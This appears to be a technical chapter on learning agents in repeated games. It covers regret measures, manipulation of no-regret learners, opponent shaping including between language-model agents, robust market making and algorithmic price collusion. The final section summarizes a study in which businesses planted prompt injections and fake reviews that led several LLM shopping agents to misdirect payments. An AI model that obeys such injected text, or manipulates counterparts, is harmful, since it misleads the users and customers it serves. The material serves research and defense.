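Suppose the buyer never raises its offer. Its guaranteed payoff falls to 0, but a profit-seeking seller gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Once the seller learns to accept, the buyer earns 39. This is the buyer's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a policy first and letting the other side best-respond.

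Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A player that commits to the right fixed mix of actions can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any learner with no external regret (defined below). The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

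A frozen agent can therefore benefit from its counterpart's learning, but its builder has to know what the counterpart wants. If the seller's costs were 70, it would learn to refuse 61 and the firm buyer would earn nothing. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a player who doesn't know what a no-regret learner wants can't always learn to steer it to the Stackelberg outcome. A player may also earn less than its Stackelberg value when it faces several no-regret learners, as in a two-learner game in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

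### Three kinds of regret

For an agent that updates in use, researchers usually replace the security value with a limit on regret. Let a_t and b_t be the agent's and the opponent's actions in round t. External regret compares the agent's earnings with those of the best single action:

$$R_{\text{ext}}=\max_{a}\sum_{t}\big[u(a,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action. A rule φ might replace every offer of 61 with 80 and every offer of 99 with 61:

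$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t}\big[u(\varphi(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

Both formulas keep the opponent's actions as they were. Policy regret instead asks how the opponent would have reacted if the agent had followed a fixed policy π from the start. If f_t gives the opponent's response to the agent's policies up to round t, then

$$R_{\text{pol}}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t}\big[u(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi))-u(\pi_t,f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t))\big].$$

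An algorithm has "no regret" of a given kind if that regret, averaged per round, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The difference matters in trade. Suppose a seller accepts 61 if the buyer offered 61 last month, but insists on 80 if the buyer offered 80. A buyer that offers 80 every month earns 20 each time. Since the seller would have refused 61 in any of those months, the buyer's external and swap regret are both zero. But if the buyer had offered 61 from the start, it would have earned 39 a month once the seller adjusted, so its policy regret is 19 a month.

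### What no external regret guarantees

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the standard algorithms. Multiplicative weights, the algorithm that can solve the small games in double oracle, has an average external regret over n rounds of at most

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}},$$

where k is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and h. For a buyer with three possible offers and gains of up to 39, this is about 2.6 per negotiation after 1,000 negotiations. The formula assumes that the buyer sees what every offer would have earned. If it sees only the result of the offer it made, the best bound that Hartline quotes for a related algorithm is about 5.9.

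An algorithm has to randomise to achieve this, for the same reason as a player of matching pennies.

In zero-sum games, such a learner keeps almost all of the security value v. By von Neumann's theorem, whatever mix the opponent played, some fixed action would have earned at least v per round on average. The learner falls short of the best fixed action by no more than its external regret, so over T rounds it earns at least Tv − R_ext. In matching pennies, multiplicative weights guarantees an average of at least −0.033 over 10,000 rounds, slightly less than the 50/50 player's 0, but it earns at least 0.967 a round against an opponent that always shows heads. In these games, the regret bound is therefore a good answer to Littman's concern that an opponent could train a learner into a bad policy and then exploit it.

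The learning rate η, which sets how fast the agent reacts, still affects how much an opponent can gain. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes two ways an opponent that knows the agent's algorithm can gain. The opponent can gain an amount proportional to 1/η while the agent is still giving up bad actions. It can also change its play faster than the agent can follow, which gains it an amount proportional to ηT over T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, both gains are 100 at η = 0.01. At η = 0.1, the first falls to 10 and the second rises to 1,000.

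### When low policy regret is possible

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied how low an agent can keep its policy regret. Their games have S states, A actions for the agent, and T episodes of H steps each. The first three rows of the table give lower bounds, meaning that for any learning agent, some game and opponent produce at least this much regret. The last row gives the regret their algorithms achieve.

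| Opponent | Policy regret after T episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers all the agent's past policies | Proportional to T |
| Has a short memory, but its response rule changes | Order √T, times a factor that can grow exponentially with episode length |
| Has a short memory and a fixed rule, but responds arbitrarily | Order of T or A^(HS), whichever is smaller |
| Has a short memory and a fixed rule, and responds consistently | Order √T |

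The first result uses an opponent that remembers how the agent played in the first episode. For example, a seller might permanently give good terms to buyers that open with one of two offers and bad terms to the rest. A buyer that guesses wrong can never recover, however well it learns afterwards.

The second result applies even to opponents that ignore the agent and switch between a few policies. If the numbers of states, steps and opponent policies are all equal, the regret is of order √(A^H T). With two actions, the factor A^H is about 1,000 for 10 steps and about a million for 20. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of growth in environments that change between episodes.

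In the third case, the rule stays the same, but the opponent may react completely differently to two almost identical policies. The agent then learns nothing about one policy by trying another. With ten states, five steps and two actions, it has 2^50, or about 10^15, deterministic policies to try.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore require the opponent to be consistent. If two of the agent's policies act the same way in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The agent then has only HSA responses to learn, which is 100 in the example. If the opponent also has two actions and reacts only to the current policy, the leading term of their bound is about 500√T. The maximum reward per episode is 5, so reducing the average shortfall to 0.5 could take about a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

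Haggling is an awkward case for the argument that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents. Suppose two buyers both open at 61, and after a refusal the first raises its offer to 80 while the second walks away. A profit-seeking seller that knows their policies refuses the first buyer's opening offer and accepts the second's. Good bargaining requires these different responses, but they are inconsistent by this definition because the buyers' opening moves are identical.

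*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T result to games in which each side sees only part of the state, as when a buyer can't see a seller's stock. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T. The extension requires that the observations reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps, and that the opponent's response change smoothly with the agent's policy. The smoothness condition compares the agent's behaviour only up to the current step, so it also excludes the seller that distinguishes between the two buyers.

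Arora's algorithm suggests a way to schedule updates. It works in blocks whose maximum length doubles each time, with one policy per block. At the start of each block, it plays the new policy for a while and discards the data, because the opponent is still adjusting. It then collects data until the block ends or a statistical test shows that the results no longer fit its model of the game. Without this test, the algorithm could follow one badly chosen policy for a large share of the episodes.

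The warm-up can be long if the opponent's memory fades gradually. If the opponent retains a share γ of its old memory after each episode, the warm-up lasts about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. Suppose each episode is one month of a five-year contract, so T is 60. A seller that retains half its memory each month needs nine months of warm-up, and one that retains 90% needs 47. A 47-month warm-up would leave the buyer too little time to learn much before the contract ends.

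The algorithms are also impractical for large problems. Arora's requires a planning step that is PSPACE-complete even when the rules of the game are known. Both papers also leave unsolved the problem of response rules that change, as can happen when a supplier replaces the model underlying its selling agent.

### Manipulating a learner that follows past averages

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent (the leader) can exploit an agent (the learner) whose external regret is zero. Hartline illustrates this with a game from Deng and colleagues. The leader chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

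| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Here ε is a small positive number. The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Down prefers Middle. If the leader commits to a fixed mix, it has to play Up at least half the time to make Right a best response, and its average payoff from Right is then at most 0. Left gives it 0 and Middle gives it −2, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

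The leader can do much better against a mean-based learner, which adds up what each action would have earned so far and almost always plays the one with the highest total. Multiplicative weights and many other popular algorithms are mean-based. The leader plays Up for the first half of the rounds and Down for the second half. With 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the game goes as follows.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's earnings | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end |
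|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

During the first half, the leader earns nothing but leaves Middle with a very low total payoff. When the leader switches to Down, Middle becomes the learner's best action, but its total takes 500 rounds to recover, so the learner plays Right for most of that time. The leader averages 0.9 a round, which approaches 1 as ε gets smaller. A real mean-based algorithm shifts between actions more gradually, but the result is nearly the same over a long game.

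The learner earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. But it would have earned 450 more if it had played Middle in every round where it played Right, so its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 a round.

Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues about a seller that repeatedly sets terms for a buyer with a mean-based algorithm. The seller can take nearly the entire value of the trade by changing the terms over time.

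Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a manipulation whose payoff is within a small fixed amount per round of the best possible, even when it knows the learner's algorithm. This offers learners little protection in practice, because the result concerns the hardest games, where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. In simpler games manipulation can be easy, as in the example, where the leader needed only a single switch.

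### Why a learner with no swap regret resists

A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches from Left to Right, it starts a new record for Right. The leader is playing Down, so Middle would have earned the learner 1 more than Right in each of those rounds. The learner soon moves to Middle, and the leader gets −2 instead of 2.

The general proof, originally by Deng and colleagues, uses the same idea. It groups the rounds by the learner's action b. Let β_b be the share of rounds in which the learner played b, α_b the leader's average mix in those rounds, and ρ_b how much more the learner could have earned per round with the best replacement for b.

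1. If ρ_b is zero, b is a best response to α_b. The leader could have committed to α_b in a single round, so it earns at most its Stackelberg value, V, in this group.
2. If ρ_b is small, the leader can earn slightly more. Hartline shows that the extra amount is at most Cρ_b, where C depends only on the game.
3. Averaging over the groups limits the leader's payoff per round to

$$\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)=V+Cr,$$

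where r is the learner's average swap regret. As r goes to zero, the leader loses its advantage.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The learner runs one copy of an algorithm for each action, and each copy recommends what to play when the agent would otherwise play that action. Suppose the copy for 61 recommends 61 with probability 0.9 and 80 otherwise, while the copy for 80 recommends 61 with probability 0.3 and 80 otherwise. The agent plays the mix that these recommendations leave unchanged. Here it offers 61 three-quarters of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each copy then learns from the results, weighted by how likely the agent was to play that copy's action.

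With k actions, the bound on average swap regret is √k times the bound for external regret, so reaching the same level can take k times as many rounds. For a learner choosing among 100 prices, that can mean 100 times as many. With two actions, no extra rounds are needed, because any learner with no external regret then also has no swap regret, as Deng and colleagues proved.

### Where this protection runs out

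Low swap regret limits the leader to its Stackelberg value, but that outcome may already be bad for the learner. In the negotiation that opens at 61, suppose the seller commits to refusing the first offer. The buyer's best response is to raise its offer to 80, so both sides earn 20. The seller hasn't manipulated the buyer in the technical sense, but the buyer earns 19 less than if it had committed first. If both sides commit to holding firm, neither earns anything.

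The protection can also take many rounds to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns ε if it answers Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with an average regret of r could still let the leader earn r/ε a round. If ε is 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 could let the leader earn 0.5 a round. For a learner set up for payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound would guarantee a limit of 0.1 a round only after about 5.5 million rounds.

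Hartline notes that ordinary swap regret isn't enough in Bayesian games, where players have private information, or in extensive-form games, where they move in sequence. Haggling with a seller that hides its costs has both features, so a builder can't assume that an off-the-shelf algorithm with low swap regret will resist manipulation in a real negotiation. Researchers have developed stronger kinds of swap regret for such games.

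Several learners can also be vulnerable together even when each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes two learners that each try to match a leader's choice of 0 or 1, while the leader wants the learners to disagree. If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to 50/50 and disagree about half the time, because they randomise separately. If the leader chooses at random with any fixed probabilities, chance imbalances in its choices push both learners the same way, so they agree more often. Alternating therefore earns the leader more than any fixed mix. The proven advantage is only about 0.00001 a round, although the true figure may be larger.

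They also give algorithms that protect all the learners at once, provided the learners agree on the method in advance and know one another's payoffs. Each learner has to compute a Nash equilibrium every round, which is generally intractable in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable under standard assumptions. Firms that buy from the same supplier might also break the law by sharing that much information.

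An agent that resists manipulation doesn't always earn more. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner that doesn't know what its opponent wants. It proves that no other algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret algorithm against every type of opponent and substantially better against some. Multiplicative weights lacks this guarantee in some games. But the paper cites work on contracts in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. It suggests starting with the outcomes that a no-swap-regret learner allows and adding others that would help the learner if its guess about the opponent is right. The results cover two-player games without private information or sequences of moves.

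Low swap regret may even make a learner easier to lead to the Stackelberg outcome. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds a leader needs to find its best commitment grows polynomially with the number of actions if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if the learner is mean-based.

### Opponent shaping

The leader in Hartline's example follows a plan that a person worked out. Opponent shaping lets an agent learn such plans itself. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2018. Rational policy gradient, which Lauffer and colleagues developed to train rational adversaries, uses the same basic calculation as LOLA.

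In the negotiation that opens at 61, an ordinary learning buyer adjusts x, its probability of raising the offer, by following the slope of its own payoff. That slope is 20y, which is never negative, so the buyer learns to raise more often. The seller's slope is 20x − 1, so it learns to refuse more often whenever x is above 0.05. If both start at 0.5, the seller ends up always refusing, the buyer ends up always raising, and the buyer earns 20.

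A LOLA buyer takes the seller's next learning step into account. If the seller's step size is β, the buyer follows the slope of

$$u\big(x,\;y+\beta(20x-1)\big)$$

with respect to x. At x = y = 0.5, this slope is 10 − 400β. When β is above 0.025, the slope is negative and the buyer learns to raise less often. If x falls below 0.05 and stays there, the seller learns to accept 61 and the buyer earns 39. If β is smaller, looking one step ahead isn't enough, and the buyer still moves towards giving in.

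A seller can use the same method to teach an ordinary learning buyer to pay 80. If both sides use it, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, so the calculation is no longer justified.

LOLA also requires knowledge or estimates of the other side's payoffs and learning rule, which a buyer can rarely obtain. Later methods avoid this requirement. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues developed a model-free approach that treats each complete episode as one step in a longer game. The agent learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to better results after the opponent has updated.

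*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether language models can influence how their counterparts learn. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts model-free shaping to language models by using structured text prompts. In repeated games with small payoff tables, one model learned to influence the other's learning only through its moves. The technique can exploit a learner or encourage cooperation. These games are much simpler than free-form negotiation, but the result shows that shaping does not require access to the other model's weights.

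Low swap regret limits what a shaper can gain in simple two-player games, since the proof covers every strategy the shaper might use, including a learned one. A shaper can still discover that it benefits from committing to a strategy.

### Freezing, retraining or learning online

Freezing the buyer's policy makes sense if the builder has a good worst-case policy or knows enough about the seller to commit to a better one. The seller may eventually find any remaining weakness, but it can't alter the buyer's policy. The builder can also test the exact version in use. If costs or contract terms change, though, the buyer will keep following a policy trained for the old conditions.

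Retraining on a schedule lets the builder test each version before releasing it, but it hardly reduces manipulation if the agent retrains on all its past data. A buyer that retrains every month on all its past negotiations behaves much like a mean-based learner with a delay. Suppose the learner in Hartline's game updates only every 100 rounds. It plays Left for the first 600 rounds and Right for the last 400, so the leader still averages 0.8 a round, compared with 0.9 when the learner updates continuously.

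Training only on the latest month's data solves the problem in this game, because the learner moves to Middle by the month after the switch to Down, and the leader can then make no lasting gain. In matching pennies, however, an agent trained this way shows whichever side would have won last month, so it loses every round to an opponent that changes sides each month. Choosing how much data to keep therefore cannot replace using an algorithm with a regret guarantee.

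Online learning makes the most sense when the agent has many similar negotiations and few possible actions, because the regret bounds then become small within a useful time. The bounds won't shrink fast enough for a buyer with 100 possible prices and a few hundred negotiations a month. Online updates also leave no time to train new adversaries against each version of the agent.

A builder can combine these options by freezing the limits and letting the agent learn within them. A fixed cap of 100 on payments still prevents losses, but the buyer might learn to pay 99 every time. A tighter cap would prevent this but would also rule out some worthwhile deals.

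### What to monitor

The main way to monitor a frozen agent in a zero-sum game is to compare its average payoff with the security value. Results in matching pennies have a standard deviation of about 1 a round, so an average over 2,500 rounds has a standard error of 0.02. If a supposedly exact 50/50 player averages −0.06, three standard errors below the security value of 0, something is probably wrong with the policy, the random numbers or the builder's description of the game. In trade, payoffs also depend on outside factors such as material costs, so comparisons between suppliers are more informative than a single trend.

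The builder of a learning agent should track swap regret separately for each action and restart the count whenever the agent changes its usual action. In Hartline's game, this would show within a few rounds of the switch to Right that Middle was doing better, while the long-run totals wouldn't show it until the game was over.

A buyer doesn't see what its other offers would have earned. It can estimate this by occasionally making those offers at random and dividing each result by the probability of making that offer. If the buyer offers 61 in 5% of negotiations, each accepted offer of 61 counts as 39/0.05 = 780 and every other negotiation counts as 0. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Even if the seller always accepts 61, bringing the standard error down to 5 takes about 1,200 negotiations. A firm with a few hundred negotiations a month couldn't do this before the seller's next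 update.

Estimating policy regret from records of past negotiations requires a model of how the seller would have reacted to a different policy. The most direct test is to run a different fixed policy with some suppliers for several of their retraining cycles and ignore the results from the first few cycles. The suppliers need to train their agents separately, because a shared selling agent would react to a mixture of the two policies.

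The builder can also watch for changes in the seller. Arora's test compares how well the current model and the best alternative explain the data so far, allowing for random variation. A buyer could apply the same idea to the seller's replies. If last month's model of the seller suddenly predicts them badly, the supplier has probably changed its agent. The buyer can then fall back on a policy with a known guarantee while the builder gathers new data and trains new adversaries against the next version.

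## Worked case: market making and pricing

A market maker that buys a unit at 99.3 and sells it at 100.7 earns the difference, or spread, of 1.4. But buyers and sellers rarely alternate. A market maker that has bought five units and sold none holds an inventory, and it loses 10 if the price falls by 2.

Market making suits worst-case training because the builder can treat the whole market as one opponent whose gain is the agent's loss. Setting prices against rival sellers is a harder case, since rivals want their own profit and may earn more when the agent profits too.

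### Quoting against a hostile market

Spooner and Savani started from a standard model with 200 steps per episode. At each step, the market maker chooses how far from the current price to place its two quotes. Orders for one unit then arrive at random on each side, at the rate

$$\lambda=A\,e^{-k\delta},$$

where δ is the quote's distance from the current price, A measures how busy the market is, and k measures how quickly orders dry up as the quote gets worse. A closer quote trades more often but earns less per trade. If the price has no drift, expected income λδ is highest at δ = 1/k. With the standard values A = 140 and k = 1.5, the best quotes are 0.67 from the price and earn about 69 per episode.

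The adversary sees the market maker's inventory and sets the drift, A and k at every step, within fixed limits. The game is zero-sum. The table shows how agents performed after training, in the standard market with no adversary. The Sharpe ratio is average earnings divided by their standard deviation.

| Training | Average earnings | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
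| Standard market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 1.42 |
| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 1.36 |
| Adversary controls A only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 1.46 |
| Adversary controls drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 1.43 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.44 |
| Standard market, with a penalty for holding inventory | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.60 |

Training against the full adversary nearly halved the variation in the market maker's earnings and reduced its average earnings by about 3%. Customers paid almost the same spread as before, so the market maker bore nearly all of the cost.

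The adversary helped only when it controlled the drift. An adversary that controls A keeps orders scarce, which lowers income without making inventory riskier. A simple penalty for holding inventory achieved a similar Sharpe ratio, but with a wider spread. A penalty one-tenth as large kept the spread at 1.44 and reached a Sharpe ratio of 8.94, so training against the adversary has a modest advantage over a well-chosen penalty.

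### Letting the agent decline to quote

Real market makers can sometimes stop quoting. The London Stock Exchange requires registered ones to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading, and Deutsche Börse's cash market requires 50% of daily trading hours, averaged over the month. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) let the agent do the same. They trained an adversary, then a market maker that always quotes, then a second network that decides at each step whether to use both of the market maker's quotes, one or neither.

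After training against the full adversary, the agent hardly used its freedom to withdraw. It quoted on both sides 99.6% of the time, and its Sharpe ratio rose only from 16.54 to 16.64. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stored quotes already controlled the risk and that one unit of inventory can do little damage. The test was also easy, because they evaluated the agents in the standard market, where the price has no drift and agents have little reason to withdraw.

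Their results also make the benefit of an adversary less certain. Random conditions alone raised the always-quoting agent's Sharpe ratio from 5.93 to 14.79, most of the way to the 16.54 it reached with the full adversary. In Spooner and Savani's experiments, random conditions had barely helped. The two teams used the same market model but different learning algorithms, so the benefit of an adversary may depend heavily on the algorithm.

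### A more realistic market

Yang and Xu added two features of real markets. Orders come in clusters, because each trade makes another more likely for a while, and each trade moves the price against the market maker. Their adversary picks six market parameters at the start of each episode and can't change them until the next.

The study compared four kinds of training in 19 test markets, averaging over five random seeds. Its main measure was the average return in the worst 10% of runs. The "earlier adversary" below is the study's version of Spooner and Savani's method. It controls only three parameters and, unlike the original, sets them once per episode.

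| Test market | Standard market | Random conditions | Earlier adversary | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Rising price | −1.6 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 |
| Falling price | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Strongly clustered orders | 7.9 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 24.3 |
| Extreme: rising price, few orders, clustering and price impact | −4.9 | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Lowest result in any of the 19 markets | −5.1 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

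The agent trained against the earlier adversary beat the one trained under random conditions in only nine of the 19 markets. Yang and Xu attribute the earlier adversary's failures mainly to clustered orders, drift combined with frequent trading, and differences in how busy the markets were. The direction of the price is a simpler explanation. The agent trained against the earlier adversary did better in all six markets where the price rose and worse in all five where it fell. In the eight markets without drift, the two agents were within 1.2 of each other.

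Inventory explains this split. The randomly trained agent ended its episodes about 1.5 units short on average, having sold units it didn't own. A short position gains when the price falls and loses when it rises. The agent trained against the earlier adversary was only about 0.5 units short, so it gained less from falling prices and lost less to rising ones. Worst-case training should produce this behaviour, and it gave this agent the better result in its worst market, a benefit that doesn't show up in a count of wins across markets.

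The new method did better than training against the earlier adversary in all 19 markets and better than training under random conditions in 18, but several things changed at once. The new agent has an LSTM, a network that reads its last 40 observations in order and can carry information forward. The other agents receive the same observations but have no such memory. The new adversary also controls six parameters, the same number that vary in the random conditions, while the earlier one controls three. An agent with an LSTM trained under random conditions would have helped to separate these effects, but Yang and Xu don't report one.

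The paper argues that memory helps the agent recognise clusters of orders. This can't be the whole explanation, because the new agent also did much better in the standard market, which has no clusters.

Alternatively, the other agents may not have finished learning. In the standard market, Yang and Xu's ordinarily trained agent earned 15.0 on average and their new one 27.0. Ordinarily trained agents earned about 67 in both earlier studies, close to the theoretical maximum of 69. Yang and Xu trained for 800,000 steps, equivalent to 4,000 full episodes, whereas Spooner and Savani trained for a million episodes. Unless the simulations differ in some other way, all four agents earned far less than they could have, and the LSTM may have learned faster.

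### An adversary that never trades

In all three studies, the adversary sets market conditions within bounded ranges. Spooner and Savani describe it as a stand-in for other traders who want to profit from the market maker, but it never places an order.

This leaves out two important kinds of counterpart, better-informed traders and rival market makers. Better-informed traders buy just before the price rises, whereas orders in these models don't depend on where the price is about to go. A rival market maker can place its quotes slightly closer to the current price, take the most profitable trades, and adjust again when the agent responds. The box represents this competition only as a lower limit on how busy the market can be. Spooner and Savani leave competition between market makers to future work, as do Yang and Xu.

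A rival market maker would also try to maximise its own earnings rather than minimise the agent's, and both firms earn more if neither narrows its spread. Sellers of ordinary goods face the same choice when deciding whether to cut prices.

### A cautious seller among profit-seeking rivals

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to make. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 100 − p + r/2 units. Its profit is highest at a price of 50 + r/4, so it should charge less when its rival does.

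A hostile rival would give its product away. The seller's best response is to charge 50, which guarantees a profit of 2,500. The table compares this with other prices the two sellers might both charge.

| Price charged by both | How they might arrive at it | Profit for each | Profit if the rival charges 0 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | Both assume a hostile rival | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| 62.5 | Both assume the worst rational rival | 4,297 | 2,344 |
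| 66.7 | Ordinary competition, each best-responding to the other | 4,444 | 2,222 |
| 100.0 | Joint profit as high as possible | 5,000 | 0 |

Here worst-case training costs the sellers money and lowers prices for buyers. Lauffer and colleagues' rationality requirement removes most of this effect. A profit-seeking rival would charge 50 even if the seller gave its product away. A seller that considers only such rivals therefore charges 62.5, close to the competitive price.

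If the products are identical and every buyer chooses the cheapest, a hostile rival can always take every sale. Every price above cost then has a worst-case profit of zero, so training has nothing to improve, as with the seller that refuses every offer.

### How learning sellers reach high prices

Sellers that learn from experience may end up charging well above the competitive price without any agreement. Researchers call this algorithmic collusion, although it may not count as collusion under the law. The best-known experiments use Q-learning. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers reached high prices after about 1.5 million rounds without being programmed to cooperate.

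There is also evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pricing software increased margins in local markets with only two stations, but only if both used it. This suggests that the interaction between the algorithms mattered. However, the algorithms in laboratory experiments may differ from those the firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning, and notes that collusion in experiments can depend on details of the algorithm.

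In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of sellers in a market where the cheapest wins every sale. Most standard learning algorithms drove prices down to about cost, although many needed hundreds of thousands of periods. Prices fell that far in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve an algorithm called UCB. When two UCB sellers competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

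Whether language models kept prices high or moved them towards cost depended on how the researchers deployed them. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When the models instead saw summaries of their own profits and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 periods, their prices moved towards cost if they played each other. In some mixed pairings, one model set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it, which could keep both prices well above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs to examine these deployment choices as well as the model and its prompt.

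High prices don't require threats either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that a seller drawing its prices from a fixed distribution can earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue against any rival with no external regret. The rival also does well by its own standard while buyers pay high prices to both sellers, so a regret guarantee protects the seller that has it but not its customers.

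### Does robustness break collusion?

The closest evidence on worst-case assumptions in pricing comes from *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), which studied pretrained sellers that meet new rivals and have limited time to adapt. Q-learning sellers colluded less when they started with pessimistic estimates of their future profits. The researchers interpret this pessimism as expecting a less cooperative rival. Differences in the sellers' costs also reduced collusion sharply. But pessimistic starting values fade as a seller learns, so they are a weaker measure than training against a hostile rival throughout.

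Luo and colleagues also tested each policy against a rival that best-responds to it, choosing the most harmful response when several were equally profitable. Some Q-learning policies passed and still kept prices high, because cooperating was the rival's most profitable response. Tit-for-tat encourages cooperation in the same way in simpler games. It cooperates until the other side stops, then copies it. A builder who uses only this test could therefore approve a seller that no rival can exploit but whose customers overpay.

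Robustness to unfamiliar rivals could help collusion survive. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning sellers and then matched them with new partners. Collusion consistently broke down because the sellers had overfitted to each other's habits. But when the researchers let each seller see only its own previous price, the sellers learned simpler patterns, and high prices survived in some of the new pairings. Training against varied opponents also discourages overfitting, so it might have the same effect, though the researchers didn't test this.

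### Proposals to regulate pricing algorithms

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two algorithms that learned separately may never have made one. Hartline describes a proposal that avoids this problem by auditing each seller's behaviour individually. A seller counts as competitive if its average swap regret shrinks towards zero. The auditor can estimate this regret from prices and sales, without seeing source code. Any seller can comply by using a suitable algorithm, whatever its rivals do.

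The audit may need an enormous amount of data. To distinguish a regret of at most r from one above 2r, the number of rounds it requires grows as

$$\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\, r}\Big)^2\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest price, α is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, and δ is the chance of a wrong result. With ten prices up to 100, α = 0.05, r = 5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 85 million rounds before any constant factor. A seller that changed its price every minute would need about 160 years. Hartline notes that later work relaxes some of the assumptions behind the formula, including the minimum probability of trying each price.

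A cautious seller could also fail the audit. In the example above, a seller that always charges 50 while its rival charges 66.7 earns 278 less per round than it could, so its regret never shrinks, even though its customers benefit. The auditor doesn't know a seller's costs, so it assumes whichever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. It could therefore excuse some cautious sellers by assuming their costs are low, but also a seller that steadily overcharges by assuming its costs are high.

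*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes changing the seller's learning rule instead. Its method, CURB, adds a penalty designed to prevent training from settling on high prices sustained by threats of retaliation. Builders could apply it before deployment, without waiting for an audit to find problems afterwards. But it targets only high prices that depend on threats. Fixed price distributions can produce high prices without them, and Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among their pretrained sellers.

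### Manipulation and the first offer

Buyers increasingly have their own agents, which creates another way to raise prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. Their strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers, again without an agreement.

*Magentic Marketplace* measured some of these biases in 2025. Its shopping agents searched for restaurants or contractors, messaged them, and accepted an offer. In one experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, and prompt injections (text written to look like instructions to the model).

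Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made fewer than one of three possible payments to the manipulative businesses, although Gemini made 1.6 on average when restaurants used the stronger injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and injections often led them to send all their payments to these businesses.

Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time across markets and almost never accepting the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased. When hiring contractors, it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

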